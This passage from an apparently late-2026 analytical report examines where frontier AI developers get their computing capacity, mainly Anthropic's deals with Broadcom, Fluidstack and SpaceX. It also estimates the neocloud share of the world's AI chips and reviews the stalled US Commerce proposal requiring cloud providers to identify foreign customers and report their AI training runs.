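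Most of the chips come through Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, known as TPUs. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Broadcom has also offered to finance up to $42 billion of this rent at 9 percent interest, and Anthropic can add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

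The legal owner of such chips may be a company that exists only to hold them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company of this kind buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The chips are reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. If Lake Mariner is the New York site, some of the chips there belong to that company rather than Fluidstack.

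Under Anthropic Direct, therefore, Fluidstack would have no capacity in a count by chip owner, just as Crusoe has none at Abilene. Unlike Crusoe, Fluidstack can remain on site as the operator. As operator, it would probably know how many chips were running and how heavily they were used, even though it neither owned them nor sold Anthropic a cloud service.

The landlords vary by site. Cipher Digital, another former bitcoin miner, is building a site in Texas for Fluidstack and has agreed to cover the first $359 million of any cost overruns. In August 2026, the Australian firm Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Theseus's owners will be funds managed by Macquarie's asset management arm and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

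### SpaceX rents Colossus to a competitor

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting computing capacity from SpaceX, the rocket company that owns SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX's share-offering document describes access to capacity across Colossus and Colossus II, its two AI data centers in the Memphis area (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

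Anthropic took the whole of Colossus 1, which has about 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The price suggests that it also took a good part of Colossus 2. If the monthly fee had covered only Colossus 1, each chip would have cost:

$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ (220,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $7.80 an hour

That is more than twice the $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave's Blackwell chips, and many of the chips at Colossus 1 are older than Blackwell.

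The two companies later expanded the deal, which by October consisted of two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together average $34 billion a year. At $3 per chip-hour, $37 billion a year would rent about 1.4 million Blackwell chips. Anthropic is almost certainly paying a higher rate, because it told investors that capacity on short-term contracts costs significantly more than comparable capacity on long ones. But even at $6 per chip-hour, the payments would cover about 700,000 chips, or 1.8 million H100e, compared with 1.02 million H100e at the whole Abilene campus.

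SpaceX may already receive more of Anthropic's computing spending than any other supplier. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion for capacity on short-term contracts. Anthropic didn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion in revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The amounts are so close that most of the short-term spending probably went to SpaceX. If so, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's computing spending that quarter, though it supplied less than half of the capacity because its prices were higher.

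Either company can still end the deal quickly. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the version SpaceX described in June would have let either side out by early November 2026. The October version fixes one agreement until January 2027 and the other until March, and then allows 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Musk wrote in May. SpaceX presumably wanted to be able to take the chips back for its own models. It also cited the 90-day exit when the regulator's staff asked why it had not filed the agreements publicly. A short contract can therefore leave outsiders with less information about a very large supply of computing.

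Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centers open. Both sides have reasons to stop early, so the $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic might spend. But Anthropic would have trouble leaving in spring 2027, because Nscale's West Virginia site and much of the other capacity Anthropic has ordered will not be ready by then.

### Whether SpaceX is now a neocloud

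Like a neocloud, SpaceX rents very large numbers of Nvidia chips to one customer, Anthropic, and supplies the site and power. If SpaceXAI counted as a neocloud, the neocloud share of the six cloud contracts would rise from 18 to 43 percent, so this decision affects the share more than any of the choices about chips.

SpaceX is not a neocloud, because chip rental is not its main business. Customer B provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, and most of the rest came from other activities, including rockets and satellite internet. Its AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, fits the definition better, since it may earn more from renting chips to Anthropic than from selling Grok. But SpaceXAI assembled those chips to train its own models and could use them for that again within months, whereas CoreWeave has no such use for its chips and must find another tenant if a customer leaves.

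Google is the better comparison for SpaceX. It also develops frontier models and rents chips to Anthropic, and it isn't usually called a neocloud, though it has a general-purpose cloud business that SpaceX lacks. Meta may become another example, since The Next Web reported early talks about renting Anthropic $10 billion of its capacity. SpaceXAI is best listed separately, as Oracle is, and labelled "frontier developer renting out spare capacity". The label doesn't determine which rules cover it, because a law can apply to anyone who rents out processing power, whatever their main business.

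Anthropic's warning about the large clouds also applies to SpaceX. A supplier that runs the data center can see when its customer's use of power and chips changes, and SpaceXAI could compare those changes with Anthropic's model release dates. Unlike a neocloud without its own models, SpaceXAI would have a commercial interest in what it learned.

### Promises through 2045 and chips in 2025

Most of the $900.9 billion is for computing that Anthropic will use years from now, if ever. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks it down by date:

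| Period | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 8% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | 42% |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | 50% |

Half of the money is therefore for the years after 2030, partly because some power and building contracts last 20 years while the chip leases last five. A 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips, and Anthropic doesn't yet know who will supply the later ones.

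At the end of 2025, Anthropic got its capacity mainly from Amazon and Google, which had both backed it financially since 2023 or 2024. Every dated contract in the supplier table starts after 2025. CoreWeave signed in April 2026, SpaceX began deliveries in May, and the first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026. Unless Anthropic had neocloud contracts that never became public, neoclouds supplied very little of its capacity at the end of 2025.

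Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Parekh. If its ratio of capacity to spending matched OpenAI's, it had about 730,000 H100e in December. This estimate is rough because Anthropic relied heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, which may cost less per unit of computing than Nvidia's.

Anthropic's contracts were also much smaller at the end of 2025 than they are now. It had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal on December 31, 2025, but that can't be right if its purchase commitments were $54.6 billion that day. The date was probably the end of an accounting period, after which Anthropic signed many separate contracts.

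Neoclouds will probably remain minor suppliers to Anthropic for at least another year. On November 2, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, of which only $4.3 billion belonged to the conditional or terminable group. Even if all of that $4.3 billion went to Nscale and Lambda, it would be 6 percent of the year's payments. CoreWeave and the part of Lambda's contract without the lease condition could add a little.

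Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit on how much of this computing goes to training. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion, or 27 percent, went to serving customers. Most of the rest presumably went to research and training, which would be a larger share than the half that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. Kahn gives $9.7 billion as the computing and infrastructure cost of developing future models, but that is more than the entire computing bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

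These totals combine all suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that assigns jobs to chips and clouds. It says it buys short-term capacity "during periods of high demand", which suggests that it mostly uses the SpaceX chips to answer customers' requests. The SpaceX chips could still support training indirectly, by freeing chips at Amazon or Google for the next model.

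## How large the neocloud share is overall

Neoclouds owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They supplied between 3 and 13 percent of the capacity the five main frontier developers were using. Oracle owned about 5 percent of the world total and supplied between 4 and 17 percent of the developers' capacity. These figures are rough because nobody publishes a count of neocloud chips, and most of the capacity covered by the largest neocloud contracts was not yet running.

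### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had delivered AI chips with the combined computing capacity of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the four hyperscalers and Oracle owned 71 percent of this capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch had not revised the figure by late November 2026. The four hyperscalers alone owned about 66 percent, which is consistent with a claim that hyperscalers own two thirds of the world's capacity.

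| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

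The Amazon and Oracle figures come from a longform.social summary of Epoch AI's data, and the Chinese share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Microsoft figure is the 71 percent minus the other four companies' shares.

The table counts delivered chips, including those still waiting for a building or for power. Only about 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation. CoreWeave operated 781,000 of these, or 5 to 7 percent. That is slightly more than its 4 percent share of delivered chips because Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave installs chips faster than most buyers.

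### How Epoch AI infers the split

Nvidia made about 13 million of the 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data explains how Epoch divides these among buyers that Nvidia doesn't name.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3 percent, Amazon for 7.5 percent and Google for 5.6 percent. Data-center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and hyperscalers presumably don't buy gaming cards, so Microsoft's share of data-center revenue was higher, at about 21 percent. The only estimate for Oracle comes from the research firm Omdia, which counted 125,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) for Oracle in 2024 and 485,000 for Microsoft.

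Epoch AI then adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements that large cloud providers, including Oracle but not Meta, made up about half of its data-center revenue. The 2024 shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37 percent, and Oracle's was probably below 8 percent, so Epoch AI raises some of these shares for 2025. It also raises Meta's share from 11 to 13 percent, because otherwise Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI.

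The last step turns money into chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 percent less per server than neoclouds do, so each dollar buys them more. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of sales and *d* is their discount, they get this many chips per dollar compared with the average buyer:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50 percent and *d* at 10 percent, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore own up to 6 percent more chips than their spending alone would imply.

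Chips designed by Google and Amazon are easier to assign because Epoch AI credits all of them to their designer. This method will become less accurate as Broadcom supplies Google-designed chips to Anthropic.

Neoclouds other than CoreWeave are part of the remainder, so an error in the hyperscalers' share changes the neoclouds' share by proportionally much more. An error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips is about 650,000 H100e, which is less than a tenth of what the hyperscalers and Oracle own but three quarters of what CoreWeave owns.

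### Nvidia's revised figures

An error of this size is possible, because Nvidia has changed its own numbers. In May 2026 Nvidia published a split between Hyperscale customers and everyone else for each quarter since early 2024. With its next results, Nvidia reclassified some revenue and published the quarters again:

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale share, first version | Hyperscale share, revised |
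|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% |

The near-even split that Nvidia first reported for April 2026 is therefore out of date. The revision raises the Hyperscale share for the four quarters to January 2026 from 55 to 64 percent. The totals don't show which customers moved between categories.

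Epoch AI used Nvidia's earlier statements to estimate that the four hyperscalers and Oracle accounted for a little over 55 percent of the year's sales. If the revised Hyperscale category contains the same five companies, that estimate is about nine percentage points too low. Nvidia delivered roughly two thirds of its 13 million H100e in 2025, so correcting the estimate would move nearly 800,000 H100e from "everyone else" to those five companies. But the category may now include another large buyer, in which case Epoch AI's estimate could still be right.

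### Dividing the remainder

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips it can't assign to a specific owner. It has no breakdown, partly because neoclouds overlap with the other groups of owners. One such group is "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that foreign governments support, which made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds outside the United States. For example, a British project that Nscale builds with government backing would belong in both groups.

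Some of the remainder clearly belongs to others. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100e for training its driving software. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took another 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server makers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. Those chips would look like sales to small buyers outside China.

The neocloud share depends on how much of the remaining 3.4 million H100e one gives to neoclouds:

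| Assumption | Neocloud total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave only | 0.85 million H100e | 4% |
| CoreWeave plus 15 others with the same combined size | 1.7 million H100e | 8% |
| CoreWeave plus half of the remainder | 2.6 million H100e | 13% |
| CoreWeave plus all of the remainder | 4.3 million H100e | 21% |

The second row relies on the outside estimate that CoreWeave is bigger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. Those 16 companies could therefore own at most 8 percent, but this figure leaves out neoclouds in Asia and the Middle East and dozens of very small ones. The third row is the lowest share consistent with Epoch AI's suggestion that neoclouds own most of the remainder. Nvidia's revision would lower it to about 11 percent. A reasonable middle estimate is 10 percent, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 15 percent.

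### Capacity used by frontier developers

The share of all chips includes many that frontier developers never touch. Epoch AI estimates how much capacity each of the five developers was using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
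| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38 percent of total capacity if 16 million H100e were in operation. The rest ran social-media recommendations, smaller developers' models and many other things.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity is better than the lower figure of 730,000 H100e, which is what Anthropic's spending would imply at OpenAI's prices. Epoch AI relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may be biased about a competitor, but Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's chips are also cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

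The largest share a supplier could have provided is its whole fleet divided by the developers' total of 6.1 million H100e. That is 13 percent for CoreWeave, which had 781,000 H100e, and about a sixth for Oracle, which had roughly one million. Both must have supplied less than this because they had other customers. Oracle, for example, rents chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of Oracle's chips were also not yet installed.

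CoreWeave's customer list narrows its range. In the first quarter of 2026 one customer provided 45 percent of its revenue and another 20 percent, and nobody else provided more than 10 percent. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If revenue follows capacity, and if the shares were similar in December, the calculation is:

- OpenAI directly: 20% × 781,000 ≈ 156,000 H100e, or 2.5% of the developers' total
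- Microsoft: 45% × 781,000 ≈ 351,000 H100e, or another 5.7% if all of it reached OpenAI
- Meta: at most 10% × 781,000 ≈ 78,000 H100e, or 1.3%

CoreWeave therefore supplied about 3 to 10 percent. The low end may be slightly too high, since OpenAI's direct contracts were still growing in early 2026. Microsoft is unlikely to have passed on everything it rented, so the true figure is probably in the lower half of that range.

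Other neoclouds added little at that time. Fluidstack had about 20,000 H100e of chips at Lake Mariner, which Anthropic shared with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Meta had signed with Nebius only in November. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the capacity Meta rented, including from Google and Oracle, is 91,000 H100e, and Epoch gives a 25 percent chance that Meta was not yet using any. A limit of 13 percent for all neoclouds together is therefore high enough to include these smaller suppliers.

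Sites where both the chip owner and the user are public give a minimum for a supplier's share. Oracle's minimum is about 4 percent, based on the 255,000 H100e that OpenAI was renting at Abilene. For neoclouds, the only such site is Lake Mariner, at no more than 0.3 percent. The difference reflects publicity more than supply, since Oracle's biggest site is well known, while most of CoreWeave's buildings have no publicly named user.

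### What the largest sites add

Another way to estimate the shares is to add up individual data centers. On June 11, 2026, Epoch AI published estimated capacities for several dozen of the largest data centers, along with the chip owner for most of them. The totals below use the latest figure for each site and leave out test entries that repeat the numbers for a Google site in Omaha.

| Chip owner | Estimate for June 11, 2026 | Projection for June 30, 2026 |
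|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 5.36 million H100e (70%) | 6.18 million H100e (70%) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.84 million H100e (11%) | 0.84 million H100e (10%) |
| Oracle | 0.59 million H100e (8%) | 0.59 million H100e (7%) |
| Neoclouds | 0.35 million H100e (5%) | 0.63 million H100e (7%) |
| Others, or no owner named | 0.56 million H100e (7%) | 0.56 million H100e (6%) |

By the end of June, neoclouds and Oracle each had about 7 percent. The neocloud figure depends on two CoreWeave sites, Denton and Helios, which Epoch AI expected to add a combined 280,000 H100e on the last day of the month. That projection is plausible because CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts that quarter, but the 5 percent figure for June 11 is better supported.

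A list of the largest sites undercounts companies with many small ones. At the end of 2025, the list contained about 20 percent of the hyperscalers' chips and nearly 30 percent of Oracle's, but only 5 percent of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e, and the list included only the 40,000 at Denton. If the list had covered CoreWeave as fully as the hyperscalers, CoreWeave's total on it would have been about four times as large.

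Coverage has improved since. Epoch AI estimated that the list held 26 percent of the world's working capacity in March 2026. Its *Methodology* for the site data puts coverage at 46 percent on December 3, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, but it warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts are still missing and could together hold a lot of computing power. CoreWeave's average site was well below that size, at 20 megawatts at the end of 2025.

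### Revenue since the end of 2025

Nvidia's sales are the most recent evidence on the neocloud share. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of this came from Hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from the group that includes neoclouds. On the revised figures, the second group's share rose from 31 to 44 percent in a year. Its purchases nearly tripled, while Hyperscale purchases grew by 71 percent.

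Neoclouds have probably gained share, but it is hard to tell how much because other buyers in the same group may have grown even faster.

CoreWeave seems to have only kept pace with growth in the world's stock. Its fleet grew about 2.3-fold in nine months, from 781,000 H100e in December 2025 to roughly 1.8 million in September 2026. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would also be about 2.3-fold over nine months. Any gain in the neocloud share would therefore have to come mainly from smaller companies.

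Synergy Research Group measures neoclouds by revenue and defines them much more broadly, treating OpenAI as the largest neocloud and including its chatbot subscriptions. *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* forecast neocloud revenue of more than $23 billion in 2025 and almost $180 billion in 2030. Synergy's newer forecast is close to $400 billion for 2031.

These figures can't be used to estimate the neocloud share of training capacity because they include OpenAI, which is a customer of neoclouds. When a ChatGPT subscriber pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays CoreWeave, the same money can appear in the total twice. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion in 2025. If the next 15 neoclouds together earned less than that, all 16 earned at most about $10 billion, and much of the other $13 billion must have been OpenAI's.

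### Why announced deals make neoclouds look bigger

Anyone following the news would probably guess a neocloud share well above a tenth. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm's publishing arm, tracks public information about large groups of Nvidia chips. For chips of the GB200 and GB300 types, it counted the following on July 1, 2026:

| Stage | Chips | Share |
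|---|---|---|
| In operation | 100,128 | 5% |
| Being installed | 308,640 | 15% |
| Announced | 1.66 million | 80% |

Two companies on Synergy's list of neoclouds, both with very little in operation, account for up to 800,000 of these roughly 2.1 million chips, or nearly two fifths. HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia, has plans for as many as 600,000, and Nscale has promised 200,000 to Microsoft.

The index also misses many chips that are already running. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene alone had about 200,000 Blackwell chips by late May, twice the index's total for the whole world. The true share in operation must be well above 5 percent.

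Neoclouds have more reason to publicize their deals than hyperscalers do, because they borrow against the contracts and often have to disclose them to shareholders. Hyperscalers rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy, and Google has no contract to announce when it fills a building with its own chips. A list of deals therefore includes most of the capacity neoclouds hope to build but very little of what hyperscalers already have. It may also count the same chips twice, once under the neocloud and once under the company that rents them.

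### Why the training share is still unknown

The estimates so far cover everything developers do with their chips. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and development in 2025. If experiments still took most of that, as they did in 2024, fewer than 450,000 H100e went to final training runs.

The totals are so small that a single site can determine how large the neocloud share is. The first two buildings at Abilene could have supplied more than half of OpenAI's final-run capacity at the end of 2025, or none of it, depending on what OpenAI was running there at the time.

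The upper limits also stop being useful. If the other four developers divided their capacity as OpenAI did, all five together used fewer than 1.5 million H100e for final runs. CoreWeave's fleet was about half that size, so based on the public figures, its share could then be anywhere from zero to about 50 percent.

Site sizes are weak evidence that the neocloud share is low. Since August 2024, the site with the most computing capacity has always belonged to a hyperscaler or SpaceXAI. A developer planning its largest training run would probably consider sites like these first, although a large site may contain several separate clusters, and one cluster can span several sites.

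But neoclouds now have sites large enough for a frontier run. Epoch AI projected that Denton would have 250,000 H100e by the end of June 2026, about the same computing capacity as the 100,000 chips that OpenAI needed for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI doesn't name a user for Denton. If a frontier developer has trained a model there, the neocloud share of the largest runs could be much higher than a tenth, at least for a few months.

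### What could change the share

Neoclouds could gain share by turning their large contracts into working data centers. They also get new chips early, since CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first five clouds to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

Neoclouds could also supply more of frontier developers' capacity without owning a larger share of the world's chips, if those developers rent neocloud chips that now serve other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. In one simple projection by Epoch AI, their capacity grows a third faster than the world's each year, so their share doubles in two and a half years.

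Hyperscalers are growing quickly too. Nvidia expects capital spending by the five largest, among which it probably counts Oracle, to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's site data include plans for about 1.4 million H100e at Helios, Lake Mariner and Sines by early 2028, but Meta's Hyperion site alone is due to have 3.7 million by then.

The neocloud share of planned capacity depends partly on how one classifies the planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is to use up to 2 million H100e by 2028. G42 owns the site, and Synergy lists Core42, G42's cloud business, as a neocloud. Including the site would more than double the planned neocloud capacity at the large sites on Epoch AI's list.

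Debt is the main threat to neoclouds' plans. In October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described a week of investor worry about neoclouds' borrowing and asked how many neoclouds the market could support. In Japan, クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reported a forecast that more than 80 percent of neoclouds would struggle to stay independent. It noted that demand for their chips was still strong but they were relying on debt to expand.

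The hyperscalers' finances are also under pressure, though from a much stronger starting point. A June analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by the four hyperscalers and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Another analysis, from August, used Anthropic as its example and found that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier developers' growth. If a neocloud fails to build what it promised, a developer that can raise money can move its orders to another supplier, though perhaps only after a delay.

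The effect of consolidation on the neocloud share depends on the buyer. If CoreWeave bought several smaller neoclouds, the total would stay the same, but CoreWeave would hold more of it. If Microsoft bought Nscale, the neocloud share of chips owned would fall immediately, even though Microsoft might keep using the same machines. If lenders took over a bankrupt neocloud's chips and hired another company to run them, their legal owner might be a bank or an investment fund that has never operated a data center.

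## The US proposal for cloud providers to identify their customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that train large AI models. The rule would cover almost every American neocloud. But it would reveal very little about frontier training, because all five main frontier developers are American companies or belong to one. Commerce has not put the rule into effect, and President Donald Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

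### Two executive orders

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, explained in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign attackers rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are.

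Such servers are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, Trump ordered Commerce to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Under President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, providers would also have to report foreign customers that train large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers. Rented AI chips are also IaaS, so these requirements, which began as a measure against hackers, would cover neoclouds.

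### Who counts as a provider

A US provider is any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. This includes companies organized under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. American resellers count even if they own no hardware. The proposal sets no minimum company size. Commerce considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could switch to them.

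The proposal's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) also fits neoclouds well. It covers virtual machines, where several customers share one computer, and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. CoreWeave's customers can run their own software on its chips, so CoreWeave sells IaaS even if it offers few other products.

The definition of a US provider includes the foreign branches of American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries. If CoreWeave sold capacity in Spain through a branch, for example, the rule would apply in full, but if it sold the same capacity through a local subsidiary, the rule would not treat the subsidiary as a US provider.

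### What providers would have to collect

Each provider would have to run a written customer identification program. It would first find out whether a customer is American. If the customer is foreign, it would collect their name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses from which they use the account, with dates and times. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, and keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

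The checks extend to beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. Otherwise a foreign developer could avoid the checks by setting up a company in Delaware. But a large foreign company may have no individual owner with 25 percent, and Commerce left "substantial control" undefined and asked for comments on it. The definition would determine whether such a company's American subsidiary counts as a foreign customer.

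Each year, a provider would certify to Commerce that its program met the rules. It would describe its services, its foreign resellers and the tools it uses to detect large training runs, and report how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. It would not have to submit a full customer list. The government would therefore learn which neoclouds can detect a large training run, even if none of them had one to report.

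Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in a whole country, if it found a pattern of cyberattacks. Each measure would last up to a year unless Commerce extended it.

### The report on AI training

The training report would reveal much more. A provider would have 15 days to file one after learning of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model of concern. Besides the customer's identity, the report would give:

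- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and end dates
- the type of chip
- how the customer protects the finished model from theft, and any serious security incidents in the past four years

For a foreign developer using a neocloud, this would fill most of the gaps that contracts and company accounts leave. It would show that the chips were used for a training run, how large the run was and when it took place.

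Commerce did not say how large a model must be for the rule to apply. It planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed, and suggested that they might include the amount of computing used in training. Without a specific threshold, no one can say how many training runs the rule would have covered.

The reporting duty depends on what a provider knows. A provider counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and it can't escape the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. If the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model, it must report the deal.

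The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A neocloud that failed to report a $1 billion contract could therefore face a fine of up to $2 billion. Deliberate violations could lead to criminal charges.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would consider how well the system worked, whether the provider shared information about threats with other companies, and whether it helped investigators. An exempt provider would still have to file training reports.

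### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The rule is apparently still a proposal, so no provider has to follow it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, described it as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. Two later accounts of Commerce's plans also omit it. One of them, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), listed dozens of rules in September 2025, including one on reporting large computing clusters, but not this one. The closest entry was a planned proposal on cloud products in the technology supply chain, but it has a different title and is probably a separate rule.

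In July 2026 the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the Commerce Department's next steps in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The summary did not list the IaaS rule among its short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn items. The lists are selective, so Commerce may not have formally abandoned the rule, but it does not seem to be a priority.

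Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, but kept his own 2021 order. In a notice dated March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), he extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and listed the 2021 order among the measures taken under it.

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Order's status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying foreign customers | 2021 | In force |
| Restricting accounts linked to cyberattacks | 2021 | In force |
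| Making foreign resellers identify customers | Mainly 2023 | Revoked |
| Reporting foreign customers' AI training | 2023 | Revoked |

Commerce could still finalize the first two parts. It might be able to keep some of the third, because the 2021 order also covers foreign "sub-lessees", people who rent from another renter.

The training report has a much weaker legal basis. Elsewhere in the proposal, Commerce traced the report entirely to Biden's 2023 order, and the 2021 order is about identities, records and access to accounts. Commerce may still have thought the 2021 order was enough, since it listed that order, and not the 2023 one, among the legal authorities for the new regulations. A new executive order could restore the report without a new law. Biden had relied on the same national emergency for his order, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President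 of the Senate* (2023), and that emergency is still in force.

If Commerce finalized only the parts of the proposal that the 2021 order supports, providers would know more about their foreign customers, but nobody would have to report training runs to the government.

### Five companies under the proposal

The rest of this section treats the proposal as Commerce wrote it, including the parts that have lost their executive order.

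| Company | Covered as a provider? | Whom it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Yes | Foreign customers, such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Oracle | Yes | Foreign customers, such as ByteDance |
| A landlord that owns no chips | No | Nobody |
| An American neocloud renting only to Microsoft | Yes | Nobody, once it has confirmed that Microsoft is American |
| Nscale in Texas | Yes, if an American company sells the service | Nobody, while Microsoft is the only customer |
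| Nscale in Portugal | No | Nobody |

CoreWeave would have to identify the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere, and report either one if it trained a large enough model on CoreWeave's chips. For OpenAI and Meta, it would only have to establish that they are American. The same requirements would apply to Oracle, regardless of the dispute over whether it is a hyperscaler. Oracle would have had to report a large training run by the Chinese company ByteDance, but not OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra at Abilene.

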